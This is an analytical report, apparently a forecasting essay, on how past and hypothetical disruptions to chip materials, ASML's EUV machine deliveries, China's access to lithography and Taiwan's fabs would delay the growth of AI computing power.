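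Chipmakers have had two scares over neon supplies. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers that print all but the finest layers of a chip, and Ukrainian companies purified much of the world's supply from by-products of Russian steelmaking. Neon prices rose about 600% around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Chipmakers then looked for more suppliers, and laser makers found ways to use less gas. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two main Ukrainian producers stopped work. Prices again rose to several times their earlier level, then fell as producers elsewhere, especially in China, increased their output.

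A political dispute led Japan to tighten controls on exports to South Korea in July 2019. Japanese companies had to apply for a licence for each shipment of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; certain photoresists; and a plastic film for displays. South Korea bought over 90% of its supply of the last two from Japan. Each application could take up to 90 days, and South Korean chipmakers feared they would run out of the materials before the licences were approved.

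Japan approved the first photoresist shipment in August, so chipmakers never lost most of that supply. The hydrogen fluoride shortage was more serious. South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, and South Korean companies learned to make purer grades themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing throughout the controls, which lasted until March 2023.

The stoppage at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, was much shorter. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and halted its two quartz mining operations, which supply most of the quartz pure enough for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. The larger producer, Sibelco, was shipping again about two weeks later. Quartz is several steps removed from a finished chip, and the makers of crucibles, wafers and chips all hold stocks, so only a much longer interruption would have affected fabs.

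*The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026) looked at nine disasters in the semiconductor industry's history. One of them, probably the 1993 fire, took out half of the world's capacity for a packaging material. On average, chip revenue in the 12 months after a disaster was slightly above its five-year average. The number of chips sold was also about half a percent above average. This is a better measure of lost output than revenue because shortages raise prices, as the Wuxi memory fire did in 2013.

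Hutcheson's five-year average is also centred on the month being measured, so it includes the aftermath of each disaster and would partly hide a lasting decline. Industry-wide figures can hide a large loss at one company. He acknowledges that the monthly differences may be noise. His results make a collapse in production very unlikely but can't rule out a loss of a percent or two.

The lack of reported stoppages is also weaker evidence for years when demand was weak. Demand for memory chips was low in 2019 and fell sharply in the second half of 2022, when several makers were cutting production anyway. A small loss caused by missing chemicals or neon would have been easy to overlook and make up. Leading-edge fabs had no spare capacity in 2026, so the helium shock is the best evidence that chipmakers can lose a major source of a material without losing output.

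### Whether the fabs simply had enough stock

These shortages may have been mild only because they ended before stocks ran out. If so, a longer interruption would eventually stop the fabs, and the record contains little evidence about such a case.

This is a fair description of Spruce Pine, where the mines reopened within weeks, but several other shortages lasted far longer than any normal stock could cover. South Korea went without most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride for years, and much of Ukraine's neon production did not return after 2022. In these cases, stocks kept fabs running at first, but the fabs could continue only because other producers replaced the missing supply.

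South Korean chipmakers could have got through most or all of the 249 days from 2 March to Hayes's comments on 6 November on their helium stocks and remaining deliveries, without new suppliers or extra recycling. If they lost 64.7% of their deliveries, 180 days of stock would have lasted 278 days, and 120 days of stock would have lasted 185 days, until early September.

TSMC could not have done so. If it had 60 days of stock and got 88% of its helium from Qatar, the stock alone would have lasted 68 days, until about 9 May. For the stock to last 249 days, it could replace on average no more than 24% of TSMC's normal purchases, so new suppliers and extra recycling must have covered at least 64%. If Qatar's share was only 30%, the stock alone would have lasted until mid-September, and new suppliers and extra recycling needed to cover just 6%.

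The true figure depends on what share of TSMC's helium came from Qatar, which the company has not published. TSMC also had somewhat more than 60 days of stock, and gas already at sea would have added a few weeks. But even on the lowest estimate, TSMC would have had to replace some of the lost helium, and the jump in American deliveries to Taiwan suggests that it replaced a great deal.

Success in replacing lost supplies of one material doesn't guarantee success with another. Helium supplies were unusually easy to replace in 2026 because the United States had large stores and laboratories and other users could go without. Chipmakers had fewer other buyers to outbid for neon or high-purity hydrogen fluoride, so they relied on producers who could expand or improve their purification. This took longer, which made initial stocks more important.

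Asian fabs now depend more on the United States for helium, which DIGITIMES described as a new concentration risk. Any chipmaker that used up part of its stock in 2026 would have less time to respond to another shortage until it restocked. In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). New plants take months to build, and long-term contracts already cover much of the existing supply, according to TrendForce.

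## Loss of lithography machines

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chip output would not fall at first, because existing machines would keep running. Growth would stop about a year later, when chips made on the undelivered machines would have reached the market. No accident has stopped deliveries for that long. The only long loss on record is in China, where export controls have kept EUV machines out since 2019 and AI chips still trail Nvidia's by several years.

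### From machine to chip

If a fab needs six months to install and qualify a new machine, and the first chips then take the usual 24 to 30 weeks from wafer start to sale, the machine starts adding to chip sales 50 to 56 weeks after installation begins.

A new kind of lithography machine takes longer to bring into commercial use than an established one. ASML began shipping its first EUV model for high-volume production in 2017, but Samsung and TSMC did not use it commercially until 2019, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. TSMC's 5 nm chips, which relied on it more heavily, followed in 2020.

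Losing service and spare parts would be worse than losing new machines, because installed machines would then gradually fail. Nobody has published an estimate of how fast they would fail. If 5% of the working machines failed each month, output would be 46% lower after a year.

China could become the first real test of what happens when a country loses lithography machines. The MATCH Act, still a bill in the US Congress in August, would ban the servicing of machines already in Chinese fabs (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). It would therefore threaten China's current output, whereas a ban on new machines mainly limits growth.

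### Accidents at the machine makers

A fire broke out at ASML's Berlin factory on the night of 2 January 2022. The factory makes components for lithography machines, including the clamps that hold wafers in place, according to ASML (2022). The fire was out before morning, and nobody was hurt.

The fire damaged part of one building, and smoke reached another. ASML (2022) reported that production had resumed in parts of both by 7 January. The company had restarted work on components for its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expected no effect on DUV output that year. But the fire had also damaged the area that made wafer clamps for EUV machines, and ASML was still working out how to limit the effect on new machines and on the servicing of existing ones.

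Later that month its chief executive, Peter Wennink, described "significant damage" but expected no effect on output in 2022, Data Center Dynamics reported. He credited staff in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States with finding ways around the problem. His statement about output was an early forecast to investors, which is weaker evidence than a count of delivered machines.

After the March 2011 earthquake in northeastern Japan, Nikon, then the second-largest maker of lithography machines, suspended work at one of its own plants and seven subsidiaries. One site restarted after a week, and Nikon's *2nd Notice on the impact by the Major Earthquake in Northeastern Japan* listed five more to restart on 23 March. These five included a plant that made lenses and other parts for chip lithography machines. The two worst-damaged sites made cameras and parts for machines that print display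 panels, according to Imaging Resource. All eight sites had reopened by 30 March, 19 days after the earthquake.

DIGITIMES reported that Nikon had expected to ship 78 lithography machines in the year to March 2011. At that rate, a 12-day stoppage would delay two or three machines and a 19-day stoppage about four. The full loss may have been larger, because reopening did not guarantee normal production. Canon, another Japanese maker, expected to restart its optical products plant in mid-April, about five weeks after the earthquake.

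Chipmakers could also turn to ASML in 2011, since it was the market leader and its factories were far from the earthquake. They would have no such alternative for EUV machines, which only ASML makes.

### A year without new EUV machines

Suppose ASML delivers no EUV machines in 2027 and resumes normal deliveries in January 2028. About 300 machines were in use in March 2026, according to Kandek (2026), who summarises an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. ASML can make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise that by 30% in 2027 (ASML, 2026). Fabs would therefore have about 350 machines at the start of 2027 and miss about 85 deliveries during the year.

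The table assumes that deliveries would otherwise stay at 85 machines a year and the compute stock would double every nine months. It also assumes that each machine starts adding to chip sales a year after delivery, and that AI chip output falls in proportion to the drop in contributing machines.

| End of year | Machines contributing, no halt | Machines contributing, 2027 halt | Shortfall | Delay to compute stock |
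|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 350 | 350 | None | None |
| 2028 | 435 | 350 | 20% | 1 month |
| 2029 | 520 | 435 | 16% | 1.9 months |
| 2030 | 605 | 520 | 14% | 2 months |

The shortfall peaks at the end of 2028, a year after deliveries resume. Kandek's figures imply that 3.5 machines can support production of one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips a year. The 85 missing machines could therefore have supported about 24 gigawatts a year if fabs had used them only for AI chips.

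The delay is much shorter than the 12-month halt because most of the growth in computing power in this example comes from better chips and from AI's rising share of wafers. The number of machines grows by 24% in the first year, while the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold. If the stock grew 1.6-fold a year, the delay would reach about three months by the end of 2030. If all growth depended on new machines, the delay would approach 12 months and not shrink.

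The delay would probably be longer than two months, because AI chips already take most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers and their share can't rise much further. New machines also print more wafers per hour than old ones, so losing 85 new ones would remove more than 20% of capacity.

Fabs could recover some output by upgrading their installed machines, if ASML could still supply the upgrades. ASML would struggle to make up a lost year of deliveries because its customers already want more machines than it can build. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC may get 38 of the 88 EUV machines made in 2027, though it wants about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

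### China without EUV

In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since. China therefore lost a way to advance its chipmaking, but kept the machines it was already using. Huawei suffered a more immediate loss in September 2020, when US rules cut it off from TSMC, which had just begun making 5 nm phone processors for it.

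In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Replacing TSMC had taken Huawei three years, and SMIC's manufacturing process was a generation older than the one it replaced.

SMIC reached 7 nm in 2022, which experts had not thought possible on its older machines, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. SMIC used immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water, and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. The extra exposures raise costs and slow production. Tom's Hardware puts SMIC's production cycle at about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC.

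China therefore relied on foreign machines to recover, using those already in the country or those it could still import. It bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project.

China's AI chips relied on foreign parts. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

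Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that a Chinese company could supply, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

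Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also cut its planned Atlas 960 computing system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, though it brought forward the launch of the chip the system will use.

Analysts disagree about which part limits production. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) blame a shortage of processor wafers. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it thought could supply enough dies for a large domestic market. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit.

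If Epoch AI is right, more lithography machines for SMIC would not have raised Huawei's output much in 2026. They would still have let SMIC make better chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

### From a first chip to competitive volume

A country's first working chip is weak evidence of when it will be able to make millions of them cheaply. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, 13 years before commercial chip production with them began. China is now at an early stage of the same process.

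| Technology | First result in China | Large-scale commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips on foreign DUV machines | 2022 | Under way, but short of demand |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | Production began in 2026 | 2032–2038 for 7 nm chips (forecast) |
| Chinese EUV machines | Prototype in 2025, no chips yet | 2037–2044 for 5 nm chips (forecast) |

AI Futures Project based the forecasts on ASML's history. It judged that China's 2025 EUV prototype resembled the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those shipments, and adding the same gap to 2025 gives 2037–2039 for China. A second method uses the 23 years between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to the start of China's own effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038–2044.

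The history of one company, ASML, is a weak basis for forecasting China's progress. China already knows which technical approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can study second-hand parts. Better AI could also speed up its research. But China's suppliers of mirrors, lasers and chemicals are less experienced than ASML's, and Chinese fabs have been reluctant to test domestic machines on real production lines.

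Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed the EUV prototype, which scientists had built in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to the Reuters text on SemiWiki, the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If working chips arrive in 2030, commercial volume could follow in the late 2030s.

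The news since then is consistent with slow progress. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Its output was 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's production machines, and it was three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026) was similarly cautious about that month's claims of a breakthrough in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

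China has made more progress with DUV. In July a state-owned company, Aishengna, began producing immersion machines, according to a source cited in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even 20 would be less than half the number of DUV machines China imported in an average year from 2021 to 2024. The machines also needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

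### Did the controls delay China or speed it up?

McGuire, who wants the United States to keep its export controls, argues that they have held China back by years and that the gap is growing. In December 2025 he calculated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is close to his. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's first chip with roughly the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 to arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200. CEIAS puts China's processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC's.

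Before the controls, 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue came from China, according to McGuire. If Chinese companies could still buy that share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get the equivalent of 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100s, at least five times what Huawei will make. The true loss is smaller, because Huawei is not the only Chinese company that makes AI chips, and some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad.

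Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that denying China American chips speeds up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. His company would gain from looser controls, but there is evidence for his view. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market was 66% in 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has since fallen to zero. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026.

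Beijing caused some of the change in market share by telling Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. The machine industry provides better evidence that the controls sped up substitution. The toolmaker SiCarrier was founded in 2021 to support Huawei after Huawei lost access to TSMC. SiCarrier's lithography affiliate was aiming to mass-produce DUV machines in 2027 at the earliest, and Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from the affiliate, started in 2026. Chinese fabs had little reason to try such machines while they could freely buy better ones from ASML.

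However, China was trying to make its own lithography machines long before the controls. The state-backed company SMEE was founded in 2002 and still has not sold advanced machines in any quantity. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers more money and more willing customers, but so far the gains have replaced only a small part of the computing power that China lost. Huang could still be right about the 2030s if Chinese machines reach commercial volume much sooner than ASML's history suggests.

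China's experience probably overstates how long the rest of the world would need to replace ASML's output after an accident. China has to develop the machines and much of their supply chain, whereas ASML would still have its designs, its engineers and most of its 5,100 suppliers. Export controls also did little to reduce the world's total computing power, because TSMC and other chipmakers could buy the EUV machines that China could not.

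## Losing Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants

If the world permanently lost Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants, other countries would probably need three to seven years to regain today's output of AI chips. The loss would ultimately delay the compute stock by one and a half to seven years, most likely about two and a half. A two-month blockade that left the plants intact would delay it by less than two months. No shock has yet removed a whole cluster of leading-edge plants, so these estimates depend more on construction times and assumptions than on past accidents.

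### Why past accidents are a weak guide

The consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association listed three decades of disruptions to chip supply and called them "contained in scale and duration" (BCG and SIA (2021)). The worst on their list, the 2011 earthquake in Japan, shut several fabs for months and affected a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production. Even then, most of the world's fabs kept running and could help the damaged ones.

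Outside help explains many of the quick recoveries. Outside workers sped up the repair of Renesas's Naka plant in 2011, and SK Hynix's burned plant in Wuxi received machines from Korea. If all of Taiwan's fabs needed repairs at once, they would compete for the same specialists and spare parts. TSMC would also have few plants elsewhere to borrow machines from.

A conflict can also keep repair crews and parts away for months, whereas an accident ends quickly. Baker Institute (2024) notes that commercial shippers and their insurers tend to avoid an area once missiles are fired, as they did during China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022. Companies might also hesitate to build fabs elsewhere during the conflict, because a settlement could bring TSMC's plants back into operation and leave the new ones without customers.

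Past recoveries could also overstate the delay, because governments and customers would spend more on this recovery than anyone has spent on one before. BCG and SIA calculated that a one-year halt would cost Taiwan's contract chipmakers $42 billion in revenue and electronic device makers $490 billion. Device makers could therefore pay many times the normal price for chips and still come out ahead. Renesas restarted its Naka fab in half the time it first forecast, with far less money at stake.

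### What would be left outside Taiwan

In 2021 Taiwan had about 85% of the world's capacity for 5 nm processors, South Korea had the rest and the United States had none, according to *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022). TSMC has since opened a fab in Arizona that makes 4 nm chips, including some for Nvidia's GPUs. The fab supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip covers about a square centimetre, a wafer holds roughly 600 chips, so Apple's order takes about 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3 nm lines, nearly all of them in Taiwan, were due to reach 180,000 wafers a month in late 2026.

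Most of the Arizona fab's AI chips also still depend on Taiwan. In December 2025 TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that wafers from the fab had to go back to Taiwan for assembly and testing. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's first AI chip wafer made there had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. A later TrendForce report says that many Arizona chips still return to Asia for this step, but gives no percentage.

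Amkor expects to begin advanced packaging in Peoria, Arizona, in early 2028, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona's Chip Supply Chain*. TSMC plans to have a CoWoS plant in the state by 2029, according to TrendForce. If Taiwan's plants stopped in 2027, Arizona's fabs could keep making processors, but chip designers would have to find packaging at Intel, at Amkor's existing plants or elsewhere.

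Samsung and Intel are the only other companies with leading-edge processes in commercial use. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. TechSpot reports that current projects should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, though the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips. Vision of Humanity cites a projection that American capacity will triple by 2032, but still considers efforts outside Taiwan several years behind. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

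The surviving fabs might also lose some output, because Taiwan supplies memory and parts too. In December 2020, a one-hour power cut at one Taiwanese memory fab affected 10% of the world's DRAM supply, according to BCG and SIA. Two fires at a Taiwanese plant that makes package substrates, the small circuit boards that chips sit on, worsened a worldwide packaging shortage in the following months.

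TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge wafers and does about 90% of CoWoS packaging, so losing Taiwan in 2027 would probably remove about 90% of AI chip output at first.

### TSMC Arizona as a test of building times

TSMC's campus in Phoenix is the best evidence of how long it takes to set up leading-edge production far from Taiwan.

| Arizona fab | Progress |
|---|---|
| First, 4 nm | Announced in 2020, opened in late 2024, making chips for Nvidia in 2025 |
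| Second, 3 nm | Machines due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Machines due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began in December 2026, no public production date |

Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for machines, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives those for the fifth fab. The first fab took four to five years from announcement to production. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a target of the third quarter of 2027 for volume production at the second fab, which would be about nine months after its first machines arrive. If the third fab also takes about nine months from that point, it would start volume production in mid-2028.

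General estimates are similar. Hunt estimates that it takes two to four years to build a fab, equip it and bring it to full capacity. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives three to five years for construction, the same range that Wei gave for construction and ramp-up together.

An emergency programme could build a fab faster than TSMC built its first one in Arizona, because builders and suppliers there have now done the work once. But TSMC could call on its engineers and suppliers in Taiwan whenever something went wrong, and a programme to replace Taiwan's lost capacity would not have that help.

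The number of replacement fabs needed depends on which buyers they must supply. Hunt proposed two American 3 nm fabs with a combined output of 69,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3 nm output equals that of about five such fabs, and AI chips use a little under 60% of it, or about three fabs' worth. If AI companies got first claim on every new fab's output, they could regain their 2026 wafer supply long before the world replaced all of Taiwan's production. But phone makers, carmakers and armed forces would want the same wafers, and governments might ration them.

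### Machines, redesigns and engineers

New fabs would also need EUV machines from ASML. TSMC may receive about 43% of the machines made in 2027. If Taiwan's fabs hold that share of the roughly 350 in use at the start of that year, they have about 150. ASML would need 21 months to replace them at 85 a year, or 25 months if Taiwan's fabs hold half of the machines in use. Both figures assume that ASML sends every new machine to a replacement fab, which would leave none for other fabs to expand.

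AI companies would meanwhile try to use Samsung's and Intel's existing lines, but Hunt warns that these are not interchangeable with TSMC's. A company like Nvidia would first have to win capacity from customers who had already reserved it. Its engineers would then adapt the chip to the new manufacturer's design rules, order masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns), run test wafers and fix whatever made too many chips fail.

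Software speeds up part of this work. Nvidia, TSMC and the design software firm Synopsys have reported calculating certain masks 40 to 60 times faster, but Wang points out that wafers and lithography machines have not sped up to match. A redesign should take less time than a new design because the chip's logic already exists. If it took 12 to 18 months, the first finished chips would arrive after about 18 to 25 months.

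The knowledge of TSMC's engineers may be the hardest thing to replace. Much of it is tacit, meaning that they learned it by running the machines and couldn't fully write it down. Two fabs with the same equipment can have very different yields because one team has learned which of a thousand steps to adjust when chips start to fail. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that a good part of TSMC's edge reportedly lies in its engineering talent and in what a small number of people know.

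If Taiwan's chip engineers could leave, they would greatly shorten the rebuilding. The Baker Institute notes that the United States brought in more than 1,600 German rocket specialists after the Second World War, and that the US Army thought they had advanced its rocket programmes by ten years. The institute was considering what China might gain from TSMC's staff, but American, Japanese and Korean fabs would benefit in the same way. In a war, many engineers might be unable or unwilling to leave.

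Several of these steps can run at the same time.

| Step | Time needed | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Build a fab | 2–3 years | At once, if a site is ready |
| Make replacement EUV machines | 21–25 months | At once |
| Redesign chips for Samsung or Intel | 12–18 months (assumed) | At once |
| Install and test machines | 6–12 months | When the cleanroom and machines are ready |
| Make and package the first chips | 24–30 weeks | When the machines and designs are ready |
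| Reach full production | 1–2 years | Once the fab has machines to run |

Construction is the longest of the three steps that can start at once, so faster machine deliveries or redesigns would not bring a new fab into production any sooner. Because the last three steps overlap only partly, a fab started on bare ground would need three to five years to reach full production, in line with Wei's estimate. Fabs already under construction could open earlier. If there were too few experienced engineers to start all the new fabs together, a second wave might follow two years later, for a total of seven years.

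Money can shorten the delay, but only at a steep price. *GATE* assumes that the surcharge for expanding compute too fast rises with the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary capital. Fitting four years of expansion into two would therefore make the total surcharge eight times as large. The exponent is the modellers' informed guess.

### Why published estimates range from 20 months to 15 years

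Most of the disagreement between published estimates comes from what they count as a recovery.

| Estimate | Source | What has to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Unnamed report cited in *Taiwan war timelines* | Rivals "catch up" with TSMC |
| A handful of years | *Transformative AGI by 2043* | Chip supply for advanced AI |
| At least 3 years | BCG and SIA | All of Taiwan's contract chipmaking capacity |
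| 2–3 years at best, perhaps 5 | Baker Institute | Production lines, suppliers and workforce |
| Perhaps 15 years | Discussion quoted in *Taiwan war timelines* | World chip production |

The 20-month figure is the hardest to assess. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links it to a report without giving the report's title or method. A rival would need about 20 months to redesign an AI chip and deliver the first ones. Samsung or Intel could plausibly match TSMC's technology in that time, since both already sell 2 nm products, but not its volume, because a single new fab takes longer than that to build.

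*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) forecasts that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by "a handful of years". The forecast allows for much the same steps as above: bidding for Samsung's capacity, redesigning chips, fixing early yields and building new fabs. It also expects companies to hold back investment while the conflict's outcome is uncertain.

One of their reasons has weakened since 2023. They doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for scarce wafers, but TSMC now gives AI buyers priority over phone makers. They also described the opposite danger, in which AI chips already fill every advanced fab and leave nowhere to move production. The industry is moving towards this as AI takes a growing share of TSMC's 3 nm output.

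*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also uses investment plans from 2021 to show how slowly the industry expands. TSMC then planned to spend $100 billion on new fabs over three years. In July 2026 it raised its planned spending for that year alone to as much as $64 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The industry can evidently increase its spending much faster than the 2021 plans suggested, although the extra output comes years later.

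BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost $350 billion and take "a minimum of three years". TSMC would need five and a half years to spend that much at its 2026 rate, so finishing in three would take nearly twice its current budget, or large contributions from Samsung, Intel and governments. The total would be higher today, since TSMC alone is committing $265 billion to a campus in Arizona that would still not replace its plants in Taiwan. But the estimate also includes older chips for cars and appliances, which AI does not need. Three years is therefore possible for replacing AI chip production, but very optimistic for replacing everything Taiwan makes.

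The Baker Institute likewise starts from two to three years for accelerated construction, but it considers five years more realistic because the new plants would also need wafers, photoresists and gases from suppliers in many countries, and a workforce as skilled as Taiwan's. The five-year estimate fits the building times best.

In the most pessimistic forecast, from 2022, world chip production falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". It assumes that the industry would have to replace trillions of dollars of capital and relearn skills over decades. But BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 40% of the world's capacity for logic chips, which include processors. Fabs elsewhere could make far more than the whole world did in the early 2000s, unless most of them also stopped for lack of Taiwanese supplies.

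The main makers of chipmaking machines are outside Taiwan and would also survive. A delay of 15 years is closer to the forecasts for China, which has to develop its own lithography machines. The 2022 forecast is more useful as a warning about yields, because new fabs without TSMC's engineers might produce too many faulty chips for years.

### A blockade with the plants intact

A blockade could stop chips from leaving Taiwan, or fuel and materials from reaching it, without damaging any machines. Defense Priorities, a think tank, distinguishes a Chinese takeover of the fabs from a supply disruption caused by a blockade or a long invasion. The Baker Institute adds that China could tighten or loosen a quarantine at will, so it might have no clear end date.

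Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* describes an exercise by the Center for a New American Security that assumed a two-month outage at TSMC. If Taiwan's fabs kept running during a blockade, finished chips would pile up on the island and ship when the blockade ended, and the delay would almost disappear. If the fabs ran short of power or gases and had to shut down, that output would be lost. Nvidia's stock of finished chips would ease the shortage in the first weeks, although any chips stored in Taiwan would be stuck there.

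A year-long blockade would be much worse than six two-month ones. TSMC would have stopped installing machines. If it had also lost the wafers in progress, Taiwan would ship almost no AI chips for about four months after the blockade ended.

A settlement could also leave the fabs intact under Chinese control. World output might then continue while American companies lost access to it. The fabs would still need foreign suppliers to service their machines, and the Baker Institute thinks most of those suppliers would rather lose Chinese customers than defy Washington. Without servicing, output would fall gradually as machines failed.

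### Delays under blockade, damage and permanent loss

The table applies the delay model with a 9-month doubling time and assumes that Taiwan supplies 90% of AI chips. In the low cases, expansion stops while the plants are down but chip designs keep improving, so when output returns, it is half as far behind its old path as it would be if all growth had stopped. In the high cases, all growth stops during the outage.

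| Scenario | What happens | Delay when output returns | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, low | Two months, no wafers lost | 1.8 months | 1 month |
| Blockade, high | Twelve months, all wafers in progress lost | 13 months | 11 months |
| Damage, low | Every plant recovers as Naka did in 2011 | 7 months | 3 months |
| Damage, high | Taiwan loses two years of output | 22 months | 24 months |
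| Permanent loss, low | Others regain the old wafer output in 3 years | 15 months | 18 months |
| Permanent loss, high | Others regain it in 7 years | 5.4 years | 6.5 years |

The low-damage case assumes that every fab restarts after three months and reaches full production after six. The wafers in progress are lost, so no finished wafers appear for seven months. If half of Taiwan's plants escaped damage, the delay would be about three months instead of seven. The low-damage case is optimistic because Naka had the whole industry's help and did not need EUV machines.

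The high damage case assumes that buildings and engineers survive but most machines do not. ASML's deliveries would take about two years, and each machine would add to chip sales about a year after it arrived. Taiwan's output would return gradually between the first and third years, so the lost output would equal that of a complete two-year stop. Fabs elsewhere would not expand in the meantime, because new machines would go to Taiwan instead.

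This delay is longer than in the low case for permanent loss, where chips keep improving during rebuilding. How quickly chip designs advance can matter as much as whether the old plants survive. Designs would probably advance more slowly than usual with so few leading-edge wafers available.

After a permanent loss, the delay keeps growing for a while even once wafer output has recovered, because the industry would by then have been making many more chips without the loss. The top of the range, seven years, assumes that chips do not improve at all during the rebuilding. That is very unlikely over such a long period, so seven years is better read as an upper limit.

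A different calculation gives a result near the lower end. Suppose that the fabs outside Taiwan made a share 1 − f of the world's AI computing power before the loss and kept growing at the usual rate. With a doubling time of d, the delay would approach

D = d·log₂(1/(1 − f))

If Taiwan's share f is 90%, the surviving tenth needs 30 months to grow back to the old world total, and the compute stock settles 30 months behind its previous path. A five-year rebuild with steadily improving designs gives the same delay. The delay would be 21 months if Taiwan made 80% of AI chips and 39 months if it made 95%. Surviving fabs could grow faster than usual, because they would get all the new machines and the highest prices, or more slowly if they lacked Taiwanese engineers and parts. About two and a half years is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the delay from a permanent loss in 2027.

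A world recession would make any of these forecasts less reliable. According to a 2022 industry report cited by TechSpot, American economic output would fall by 11% if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving. Data centre owners would have less money for chips and new fabs, though governments might pay for the fabs as an emergency measure.

Taiwan's share is also likely to fall. If packaging plants open in Arizona on schedule and the new fabs there reach full capacity, losing Taiwan's plants later would remove less of the world's output. At a share of 70%, the same calculation gives a delay of 16 months, about half the delay at 90%. TSMC plans to have from six to more than ten fabs in Arizona, according to EconoTimes, but only the first is making chips today.

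## How far a shortage of chips slows AI progress

A year without growth in computing power would probably set AI progress back by six months to a year. Better software would keep making the existing chips more useful, but researchers need computing power to develop it. AI companies could offset some of the shortage at first by moving chips from serving users to research.

### Hardware and software progress

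Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a new training method produces the same ability with a third of the computing power, effective compute triples without any new chips.

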